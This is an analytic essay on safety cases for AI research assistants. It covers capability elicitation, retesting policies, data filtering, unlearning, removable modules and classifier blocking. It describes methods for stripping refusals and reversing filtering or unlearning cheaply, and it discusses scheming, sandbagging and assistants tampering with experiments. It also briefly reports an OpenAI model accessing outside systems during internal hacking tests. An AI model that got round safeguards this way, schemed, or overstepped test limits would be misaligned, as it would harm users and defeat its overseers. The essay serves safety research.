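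The developer can also fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself. The training tasks must resemble the test closely enough to remove any underperformance, but not so closely that they teach the model a skill it lacked. This is hard with few tasks. If a developer has ten and trains on five, the other five may include one that is unlike anything in the training, such as secretly cooperating with another model.

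A research assistant needs both kinds of elicitation because an employee might misuse it and it might also tamper with an experiment unprompted. A red team that gets the assistant to write attack code learns little about the risk of unprompted tampering.

Clymer wants the tests to produce an upper bound on the danger, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound, as does the Astra system card. The margin has to cover the difference. OpenAI applies "appropriate safety margins" and has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. Outsiders may find such margins hard to check. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* finds that leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, and without one the size of a margin can't be measured.

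### Why the developer has to keep the weights

Clymer's method applies most directly to a fixed deployment, in which neither the model nor its surroundings change, but a research assistant may get new tools every few weeks. Clymer suggests treating a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones and testing each in turn. This helps only if the developer can still act on a bad result.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), if a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic could block some of its answers or monitor it more closely. If that was not enough, it would replace the model with a weaker one, or delete the weights if it could not secure them. These measures don't work once the weights have been published or stolen, because other people have copies. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) adds that a model withdrawn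 from customers can still be stolen for as long as its weights exist.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built for very long tasks, that misbehaved during limited internal use in ways the company's tests had missed. Because OpenAI still held the model, it was able to pause access, turn the failures into new tests, and restore limited access with closer monitoring. But it found the problem only after people had started using the model. If the tests had missed a catastrophic ability instead, the inability argument would have been false for as long as the ability went unnoticed. Retesting shortens such a period, but only the margin protects the developer during it.

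### When to test again

Early policies tied retesting mainly to growth in computing power. According to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's first framework called for testing model versions fine-tuned for dangerous abilities at least every time effective training compute doubled. Effective compute includes gains from better algorithms as well as more hardware.

Version 2 of Anthropic's policy, in force from October 2024 until February 2026, required a full assessment when effective compute had grown fourfold since the last fully assessed model, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic counted months because it had no better way to estimate the effect of those methods. Testers had to show that they could not get dangerous performance from the model with the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting available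 to a realistic attacker. They had to use a version without safety training, because that training might hide the model's abilities. They also had to forecast informally whether scores would rise before the next round of testing, and leave a margin for improvements a thief or customer might make in the meantime. If they couldn't show that the model was far enough below the threshold, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed it.

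The calendar trigger mattered most for research assistants, but it was rough. On the benchmarks that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, most improvement methods produced gains larger than the fourfold trigger. A research team could therefore have used such a method for months before the calendar trigger required a new assessment, although Anthropic's responsible scaling officer could order an assessment earlier.

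Anthropic's stricter 2023 policy called for tests every three months, a sixfold buffer below the threshold, and elicitation using 1% of the compute. In a public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges falling short of it in the first year. One round of tests finished three days late because the testers were still improving their elicitation. Some tests lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer. Anthropic considered the resulting risk minimal. It extended the interval between tests to six months to avoid rushed work, and it dropped the numerical buffer because the science of evaluation could not support a precise one.

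Testing more often leaves less time for changes to accumulate between tests, but it also gives testers less time to find a model's best performance. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains that the 2025 framework tries to address this by combining "Scalable Evaluations", which take little effort to run, with rarer and more rigorous "Deep Dives". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the Scalable Evaluations are needed because models now improve more often, sometimes without a major new training run. For a research assistant, developers could run Scalable Evaluations after adding each new tool or scaffold, and a Deep Dive when the scores change.

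Anthropic replaced its version 2 triggers in February 2026. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it also analyzes any model it releases that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analyzed. If it determines that an internal model significantly raises the risk of sabotage or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The regular reports must cover any internal model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research, so they cover the most ambitious research assistants.

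The new rules depend more on judgment and contain no fixed trigger for gains in scaffolding or fine-tuning. A Risk Report doesn't have to conclude that a model is too weak to be dangerous. For sabotage, Anthropic expects the case for safety to "rely heavily on capability limitations" only at first. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, it expects to add monitoring and evidence about the model's behavior. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the reports a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

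### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI was preparing to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which it could not withdraw once they were public. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore tried to do to the model what a capable attacker might do later. They imagined an attacker who had machine learning expertise, data on harmful skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. To imitate this attacker, they trained the model with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which reward a model for good results.

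They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it biology and chemistry questions, some of which asked it to find deliberate errors in laboratory protocols. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag exercises with a command line, security tools and a browser, and blocked websites that gave the answers.

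The team mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level in both areas. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in making known threats. The team also compared gpt-oss in biology with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3.

The biology training helped a lot, partly because the model stopped refusing. It passed the expert baseline on one set of written questions, though it fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse than o3 on the others. On four tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

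The hacking training raised scores on professional-level exercises only slightly, within the margin of error, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Several other methods, including training on a stronger model's successful runs, each added no more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set.

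According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. OpenAI then released gpt-oss but not the fine-tuned versions.

The study shows that a company can test well beyond ordinary use and can't assume in advance how much the extra effort will add. It is weaker evidence about research assistants, because the team left out self-improvement, OpenAI's category for automated AI research. They thought the model was far from the danger level and unlikely to get much closer through a little more fine-tuning. Most of the hacking failures also had little to do with hacking skill. The model misjudged time limits, mishandled tools and gave up on promising approaches. A research team would try to fix these faults, and an assistant without them might gain much more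 from the same hacking exercises.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were small, that their scaffolds were simple, and that other work had found gains from scaffolds that delegate tasks to subagents. Their comparison also depends on how accurately OpenAI rated o3. In biology they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests, but they did not train it for dangerous skills as they had trained gpt-oss. If OpenAI underestimated o3, a gpt-oss score below o3's would be less reassuring than it looked.

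### Objections and replies

Critics can object that a test team cannot match the work of everyone who will later try to improve the model. Clymer concedes this for models whose weights are published. Even inside one company, the research team may be larger than the test team and have more time, and its job is to find better ways to use the assistant. The testers would then fall short on Clymer's comparison of labor and skill.

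Defenders of testing can reply that the testers don't have to invent the improvements, because they can borrow the research team's best setup. For improvements that don't exist yet, Clymer recommends forecasting and monitoring. Forecasting is the weaker of the two. In 2025 Anthropic called such estimates "very difficult given the state of research today". Monitoring can work inside a company if somebody tells the testers when the research team finds a better setup, but the objection largely stands for models whose weights have been published.

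A more practical objection is that companies often don't run the tests this view requires. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, complains in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that companies don't test versions specially trained to show how good a model can get at a dangerous skill, such as designing new bioweapons. Only OpenAI had committed to such tests, and its public reports didn't make clear whether it was running them. A commenter on the essay adds that companies sometimes have internal versions specialized for one field and don't seem to test those either.

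Other evidence from 2025 supports the same conclusion. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* finds that companies rarely test a model both with and without its safeguards. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that four companies had said their models lacked dangerous abilities, but later said their best models might have them in biology. Its author had argued earlier that the companies' test reports did not support the original claims. At least one policy still has a gap for internal use, since OpenAI applies its governance framework to internal models only "in some cases", to address the risk that they evade oversight.

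Full-strength testing could still work, and some companies do it better than others. The gpt-oss study is close to what Adler wanted, and the Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with strong elicitation in its tests for autonomous research and scheming. The basic steps are well known. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for company policies, includes trying several scaffolds, training models to use tools and reading transcripts for simple failures. But outsiders can't always tell whether a company took these steps or which version of the model it tested.

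Testing can also create the dangerous model it is meant to rule out, because testers try to make the model dangerous and may succeed. Someone could then steal it, or it could cause harm during the test. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model accessed outside systems during internal hacking tests, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities. The company paused some training and required stricter isolation for risky work.

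This objection has less force against testing the assistant itself, because the research team was going to build it anyway. The added danger comes mostly from training in harmful skills, which the team doesn't need. Testers can do that training on a few isolated copies and delete them afterwards. They can also stop once a copy crosses the threshold, because the argument has already failed and they don't need to know by how much. But if the developer needs the isolation because the model might be strong enough to do harm during a test, it is already relying on a control argument while it tests for inability.

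Small changes can also add up between tests until the assistant is much stronger than the version the testers saw. A partial remedy is to compare each version with the last one that went through a full test, as Anthropic's version 2 policy did, rather than with its immediate predecessor. Suppose a fourfold increase in effective compute triggers a full test, and three successive versions each triple effective compute. If each version is compared only with its predecessor, none triggers a test, although the third has 27 times the effective compute of the starting point. Compared with the last fully tested model, the second version has nine times the effective compute and needs a full test.

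Different kinds of improvement also have to count toward one total. Under the version 2 policy, a threefold gain in effective compute and five months of better scaffolding would have set off neither trigger, even if together they mattered more than a single improvement large enough to set one off. Quick tests of the complete assistant avoid this problem because they measure the combined effect.

Careful comparison with earlier versions still isn't enough if the developer judges danger only by how much a model adds to what is already available. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one looks like a small step beyond existing models.

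## Second view: build assistants that lack the dangerous skills

Testing an assistant at full strength shows how close it is to a danger threshold, but doesn't stop it from getting closer. The second view is that developers should separate research skills from dangerous ones, so that an assistant can become a much better researcher and still be unable to do certain kinds of harm. The gain g in the earlier sum would then stay near zero for those harms, even as the research team improved the scaffolding.

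This view is most convincing for biological weapons. The agents that Chen and colleagues set up wrote training code, ran small experiments and compared the results, none of which requires knowing how to make a virus more infectious. A developer that keeps such knowledge out of the model gives up almost nothing that an AI safety team needs. Better planning and longer runs would help the assistant use what it knows, but wouldn't by themselves supply the missing facts. Leaving out this knowledge would also protect against a malicious employee or a scheming model, since neither can use knowledge the model lacks.

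### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A model picks up most of its facts in pretraining, when it learns to predict a huge body of text. Data filtering means removing the dangerous text before pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

Their filter has two stages. First, a program looks for terms such as "pathogen", which another language model had collected from 24,453 documents on risky biology. More than 90% of documents contain too few of these terms to be flagged and go straight into the training set. A small classifier then checks the rest and removes those it rates as dangerous. The whole process took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. For the main phase of training, the team used only the word list, which removed about 8% of documents.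 They then compared a version that used both stages on the final 50 billion tokens with a stricter one that used the word list throughout.

The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about dangerous biology, their scores fell to chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge either, which matters to a research team that will keep training its assistant on other subjects.

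This resistance supports the premise that a model goes on failing the danger tests after fine-tuning.

Anyone with the right data can still overcome the barrier cheaply. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 of computing time. Getting the data is harder. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the datasets and tests they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Filtering could therefore stop a novice, but probably not a well-funded laboratory that has the weights.

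Later work makes the filter more precise. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For removing whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The effect of filtering grew with model size, which is encouraging for using the method on much larger models. The model scored near chance on two medical exams and slightly worse than usual in biology, with no loss in other subjects.

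*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also used some of the removed text as a negative example. Once every 50 ordinary training steps, the model was given a step that made it worse at predicting medical documents. An attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to bring a model of about a billion parameters back to the level of an unfiltered one on such papers, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is 20 times as much, but only about a ten-thousandth of the text in the original training. Both figures are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because *DETER* measured how well a model predicts text, while *Deep Ignorance* measured how well it answers questions.

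Text prediction and exam questions are weak evidence of whether a filtered model is still a good researcher. Maiwald and colleagues came closer by testing a scientific task, though they used protein models instead of language models. They left viral proteins out of the training data and tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved 99% as much as unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much on viral ones. Most of the loss was in one family, the retroviruses, and filtering made almost no difference in the family that includes influenza. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost ability at a cost of about $80 at most.

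Developers may not yet filter training data this carefully. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filtering out duplicates, personal data and explicit content, and leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future training runs.

### What a search tool gives back

Filtering keeps facts out of a model's weights, but the model can still use those facts if they appear in text it reads while working. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking, which is further training that disrupts how a model processes dangerous text, could prevent this. But no version resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

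Research assistants usually have a search tool, so a filtered assistant that fails a test without one may succeed in actual use. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) gives harmless examples. In one, the model misidentified the collection of novellas that marked Stephen King's major departure from horror, but answered correctly when it could search the web. Further training led the agent to avoid searching in some cases, or to ask for clarification instead of giving the answer. But the agent would still be able to search, and more training might undo this change in behavior.

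O'Brien and colleagues reply that if dangerous information is easy to find, a person could search for it directly, so the model adds little. That argument is fair for a single fact, but less so for a plan whose parts are scattered across hundreds of papers. Biologists who tested Claude Mythos 5, an advanced model from June 2026, told Anthropic that it excelled at mastering the literature and combining findings from different fields. A filtered model with strong general reasoning and a search tool might provide some of the same help. The questions in *Deep Ignorance* don't test for this, because the model could answer each one from a single abstract.

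A developer can limit the problem by letting the assistant search only a fixed collection, such as machine learning papers and software manuals. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar restriction for models whose weights stay private, where only trusted users could get access to databases of sensitive knowledge. The safety case would then be partly a control argument.

### Removing knowledge after training

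Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers prefer unlearning, which means deleting knowledge from a finished model. A common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), uses further training to change the patterns of activity inside the network. It pushes the patterns that dangerous text produces toward a random direction and keeps the patterns for other text close to what they were. If it works, the model does badly on the dangerous subject and normally on everything else.

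The removed knowledge tends to come back quickly. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), fine-tuning on as few as 10 unrelated examples restored most of the dangerous abilities that RMU had suppressed. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tried to remove harmless skills and facts from models with up to 8 billion parameters. One experiment targeted the programming language Perl. Editing a single layer made the model worse at Perl without measurable damage elsewhere, but training on eight examples restored at least half of the lost ability. Editing many layers often damaged the model's ability in another language, Bash, before removing enough of its Perl ability.

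Proud and Fram also trained two models to refuse geography questions. Both refused all 159 questions when asked directly, but when given a list of candidate answers that included the right one, they picked it about 91% of the time. A danger test made up only of direct questions would have missed this knowledge, although an attacker would have gained little from it, because the weaker model that supplied the candidates did about as well overall. None of the methods that Proud and Fram tried was both selective and durable, and they conclude that unlearning alone can't support a safety case for published weights.

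A company that keeps the weights to itself could instead repeat the unlearning each time its research team retrains the assistant, and then rerun the danger tests. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found no method that withstood fine-tuning, but showed that a developer can reapply the unlearning afterwards with little compute. The company couldn't do this for a stolen copy, so the argument would be weaker than the standard one.

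### Putting dangerous knowledge in removable parts

Developers can also decide in advance where in the network the dangerous knowledge will go. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a small part of each layer for it and then train the model as follows:

1. On text that a classifier labels dangerous, only the reserved part learns.
2. On text labeled safe, they switch the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.
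3. On text that the classifier is unsure about, the whole network learns as usual.
4. After training, they set the reserved part to zero.

This method tolerates labeling mistakes better than filtering does. If a filter misses a dangerous document, the whole model learns from it, but with this method the document mostly affects the part that the developer will remove. Shilov and colleagues used the method to remove biology knowledge from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text, about as many as after strict filtering and seven times as many as after RMU. The method also slowed the learning of everything else by 6%.

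A developer can get several assistants from one training run by building a model with several removable parts. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A vaccine team could use the model with the virology module on, while an AI safety team used it with that module off. In models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching a module off gave nearly the same result as training a separate model on filtered data. But the researchers used only about half a million tokens when they tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, and they expect a better-equipped attacker could recover part of it.

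Both methods require training from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, adapted the idea to finished mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialized subnetworks called experts. They added eight new experts to each layer, trained the model to send text on dangerous subjects to them, removed those experts, and cleaned up what was left with a light round of RMU. They then measured how much knowledge returned after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general data with no life-science examples. The table gives their results for the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. Guessing would score 25% on the biology test.

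| Version | Dangerous biology, before fine-tuning (%) | Dangerous biology, after (%) | General knowledge, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 84.0 | 82.2 |
| RMU | 44.1 | 78.3 | 82.0 |
| Removable experts | 32.4 | 42.8 | 78.7 |

The RMU row is a warning for research teams because training on subjects unrelated to biology brought back nearly all of the dangerous knowledge. The comparison favors the removable experts in one respect, because Jin and colleagues left them in place during fine-tuning and removed them afterwards, so much of the returning knowledge went into parts that they were about to discard. A company could also fine-tune its own assistant before removing the experts, then give the research team the stripped copy. The result doesn't show what would happen if an attacker fine-tuned that copy. It also varied between models. In another model, Intern-S2, the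 biology score rose from 29.6% to 55%.

Most of the loss in general knowledge was in biology and health, so it would hardly affect an assistant for AI safety work, though it would affect one for medical research.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends the idea from knowledge to habits that a model learns from rewards. When the developer detects an example of unwanted behavior during training, only a removable add-on learns from it. This might help with an assistant that learns to cheat on experiments, if someone can detect some of the cheating.

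### Training only on research tasks

A developer can also choose which of an assistant's skills to improve, and could fine-tune the model on running experiments with small models, checking statistics and reviewing papers, while leaving out biology and hacking. This training doesn't remove skills, so it can't make a model safe if the model already has a dangerous one. It may even restore a skill that the developer has tried to remove, as the RMU result shows.

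The order of the steps therefore matters. Filtering should come before the research training, since filtered models still lacked the filtered-out knowledge after unrelated fine-tuning. Unlearning should come after the research training, and removable experts should stay in the model until that training ends.

A narrow model can still be unsafe. The protein models that Maiwald and colleagues studied can't write code or hold a conversation, but models of this kind could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, and their small size makes them easier to modify.

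### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want to leave out goals instead of knowledge. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own. To prevent it from doing so, they would use a training objective that doesn't depend on how the system interacts with the world. One of its main uses would be helping researchers build smarter AI safely, a task they consider particularly dangerous to give to agents.

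A system without goals could still know a great deal about viruses, so its lack of goals offers no protection against a person who wants a weapon. The lack of goals is meant to protect against scheming. Even for scheming, the claim is closer to "the system is trustworthy" than to "the system is unable to scheme", because a system that can predict what a schemer would do has much of the necessary skill and lacks only the goal.

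*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by Bengio's team, gives a formal argument for the proposal. The predictor learns to estimate how probable statements are, and training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. To be dangerous, it would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper proves that this is unlikely under certain assumptions about training.

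But research also takes planning and action. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes systems that form hypotheses, design and run experiments, process the results and start again. The Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that goes from an idea to a finished paper by itself, and one of the system's papers passed peer review at a conference workshop. A pure predictor could help at every stage, for example by estimating which experiment would settle a question, but a person would have to run the experiment. Chen and colleagues would have had to give up the two days of unattended work.

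The 2026 proposal gets around this by adding planning and action through external scaffolding constrained by guardrails. The assistant can then run experiments, but it has also become an agent, and the proposal acknowledges that its guarantees don't prevent such use. An inability argument would have to cover the predictor and its scaffolding together, as DeepMind's reviewers wanted for Gemini. The combination may well be safer than an agent that picked up its goals by accident in training, but that would be because its predictions are honest and its guardrails work, not because it is unable to act.

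### Blocking an ability the model still has

Anthropic has released one model in two forms that have the same weights but seem to differ in ability. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, is for general use, and Claude Mythos 5 is for a small number of vetted partners. In Fable 5, classifiers check for requests that involve cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, or the development of frontier AI. When a classifier is triggered in Anthropic's apps, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Fable 5 therefore does about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, while Mythos 5 scores far higher at writing attack code.

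An inability argument has to hold even after someone strips away a model's safeguards. Fable 5 may seem to ordinary users to lack these skills, but without its safeguards it is essentially Mythos 5. Anthropic considers the cybersecurity safeguards extremely difficult to break, "though not impossible". It also thinks that a determined, highly capable state could have a significant chance of getting at the model's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. The case for releasing Fable 5 therefore depends on the classifiers and on Anthropic's security, as a control argument does. Inability supports the case only where the model falls below a threshold even without safeguards. Anthropic judged that it did for new biological weapons, though with much less confidence than for earlier models.

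Blocking has practical advantages. A company can lift a block for a vetted biologist without training another model, and it can improve a classifier after release. But classifiers also stop harmless work. Anthropic put wide coverage ahead of precision to launch Fable 5 sooner.

Removable modules offer a similar choice between versions, and a thief who steals a stripped copy doesn't get the missing module. But to serve vetted users, the developer has to keep the full version, which needs the same protection as Mythos 5.

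### When the useful skill is the dangerous one

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for biology because the knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training text. They don't expect it to work as well against general tendencies such as toxic language. A research assistant must also be able to do its job without the filtered knowledge, and AI safety work doesn't require knowledge of weapons biology.

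Hacking is only partly separable from the skills a research assistant needs, because ordinary debugging also involves finding flaws in code. When Jin and colleagues removed hacking knowledge from three models, general scores barely changed in two of them. In the third, Gemma 4, a mathematics score fell from 63% to 54%, although the gap shrank to about two points after fine-tuning. Their hacking test was multiple-choice, so a model that failed it might still be able to break into a computer by trial and error. Sabotage is even harder to separate, because an assistant that studies deceptive models has to know how models deceive people and how monitors detect the deception.

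Automated AI research does not meet the condition at all, because the assistant couldn't do its job if the developer filtered out machine learning.

A developer might be able to divide the skills more finely. Anthropic's classifiers for frontier AI development target work on pretraining pipelines, systems for training across many machines, and AI chip design, and Anthropic expects them not to affect most AI research. A developer could try to keep the same specialties out of an assistant, which could still run small experiments like those of Chen and colleagues. However, much of this specialist knowledge is in published papers and manuals, where an assistant with a search tool could find it. The assistant would also keep its general research skills, which a team building a more powerful model needs as much as a safety team does.

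## Third view: rely on weaker models and limit how capable assistants become

A developer that can't separate a research assistant's useful skills from its dangerous ones can still keep the whole assistant weak. The third view is that AI safety researchers should work with models comfortably below the danger thresholds, and developers should delay stronger models until they have a better way to show that those models are safe.

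This view is appealing because a model that starts far below the threshold can stay below it even if its developer makes mistakes. In the earlier invented example, three improvements and a small testing error took a model from 8 hours to about 90, past a threshold of 64. With the same improvements and the same error, a model that started at 1 hour would reach only about 11. Its developer could let the research team add all three improvements without depending on precise tests, filtered data or the model's good intentions.

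Weak models that are already in wide use also add little new danger when used cautiously for safety work, according to *LLMs for Alignment Research*, an essay written when Claude 3 was new. The essay argues that society is already gambling on the safety of such models. It doesn't extend this argument to every use.

Some of the people who build the strongest models also want more time. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling at full speed for much longer. (Alignment means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend.)

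### Why weak models may stay useful

People often object that safety research on today's models will soon be out of date because the dangerous models will be very different. The 2025 essay *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety work* mostly accepts this but gives two reasons why models about as strong as today's could still matter.

One reason is that developers may be unable to build much stronger models and still be confident that those models aren't scheming. The strongest model they can trust might then resemble today's, even after far more powerful ones exist, and what researchers had learned about using models like today's would still be useful. The essay predicts that the best trusted models will be much more capable than current ones, but it calls the opposite plausible, especially if AI advances quickly.

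Some experiments need a trusted model. For example, to test whether a new method can detect hidden misbehavior, researchers might train one copy of a model to misbehave subtly, leave another copy alone, and check whether the method can tell them apart. If the untouched copy was already scheming, the comparison is invalid. Trusted models could also help expose sandbagging. Researchers could measure how a skill grows with model size among trusted models, extend the trend, and suspect sandbagging if a stronger model falls well short of it.

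The other reason to experiment on small models is that they need less computing power, which may become scarcer than labor once AI systems do most of the work of designing and running experiments. In the essay's example, an experiment takes a million runs of a large model, and the AI researcher needs only a thousand to set it up. If ten times as much effort on the design let the experiment use a model that needs a hundredth of the computing power, the total would fall from 1,001,000 runs of the large model to the equivalent of 20,000, about a fiftieth. This assumes that the smaller experiment is as informative, and the essay predicts some loss in practice.

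This second reason supports using weak models as the subjects of experiments, which is different from using them as research assistants. In the example, the AI researcher costs a hundred times as much to run as the model it studies. Chen and colleagues similarly used Opus 4.8 as the researcher and small models as its subjects. The argument from trust applies more directly to assistants, because an assistant that schemes can rig an experiment even if its subject is harmless.

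The essay also leaves open how to establish that a model can be trusted. If weakness is the only acceptable grounds for trust, the strongest trusted model may already be an old one, since Anthropic's case for Opus 4.8 relied partly on good behavior.

### Three kinds of restraint

A developer can limit an assistant's capability by not training a stronger model, by not fine-tuning or scaffolding its current model, or by not giving that model tools. All three make the assistant less capable in daily use, but only the first does much to support an inability argument.

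The argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous has to hold for the best realistic setup. Leaving out the notes file and the helper copies doesn't show that the model would fail with them. If the weights are public or stolen, someone else can add both, and can probably afford some fine-tuning too. If a company never trains the stronger model, nobody can steal it or improve it in these ways.

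Avoiding fine-tuning has some value for a company that keeps its weights secure. A model can't use a skill it has never learned, and long training on new material might teach it one. But the safety case then depends on the company's promise not to fine-tune, and on the model not learning the skill while it works. The standard argument is supposed to hold without such promises.

Withholding tools has even less to do with inability. An assistant without internet access may be unable to attack an outside computer, but relying on that restriction is a control argument. It fails if someone restores the connection or the assistant finds a way around the restriction. Withholding tools can still be a sensible precaution, as long as the developer doesn't count it as evidence that the model is weak.

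### Ability that nobody has measured

Restraint in scaffolding and fine-tuning can even make an inability argument less reliable. A team that never tries to get the most out of its assistant may not learn what the assistant can do. Any ability the tests miss is the term u in the earlier sum.

The danger comes when the developer uses those tests to decide how strong the next model may be. Suppose two companies have the same model, whose true limit is about 11 hours. One tests it well and measures 8 hours. The other uses a basic scaffold and a small token budget and measures 2 hours. The second company thinks it has five doublings left before the 64-hour threshold, when it really has two and a half. If it keeps building stronger models until it measures 16 hours, it will think it has two doublings left, but with the same shortfall the true limit will be about 90 hours, well past the threshold.

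An error of this size is realistic. The shortfall in the example is 2.5 doublings, and on AISI's hacking tasks a larger token budget alone added 2.8 doublings.

People disagree about how much untapped ability current models have. Those who think there is a lot point out that companies put more effort into building the next model than into understanding the last one, and that people keep finding new uses for old models years after release. Those who think there is little reply that reinforcement learning now draws out much of a model's ability before release, at least on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Both sides can be right about different skills, because companies have strong commercial reasons to develop a model's programming ability fully and much weaker ones for tasks they don't sell. A research team that relies on restraint should therefore worry most about dangerous abilities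 far from its own work.

The remedy is to push the model harder in danger tests than researchers do in their daily work. A developer can run the tests with strong scaffolding, large budgets and fine-tuning, then give its researchers a plainer assistant. The drawback is that a method that gets more out of an old model will often work on a newer one too, so careful testers may also advance the state of the art.

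### Altman and Brockman's proposal for common limits

Restraint by one company does little if others continue, so several leaders of AI labs want the labs to limit themselves jointly. On November 30, 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before exceeding each limit, a lab would have to show it had sufficient safeguards. Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and that every leading lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

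As a shared yardstick they suggested perplexity, which Pachocki had put forward eight days earlier. It measures how well a model predicts text. For each token in a sample that the model hasn't seen, testers record the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Over N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

so a model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero, and lower scores are better. Researchers also call this quantity pretraining loss when they measure it at the end of pretraining.

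In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of the seemingly varied techniques in modern AI harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict. He expects further transformative abilities to appear as models enter the range of about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's scale, but he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to cross a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning.

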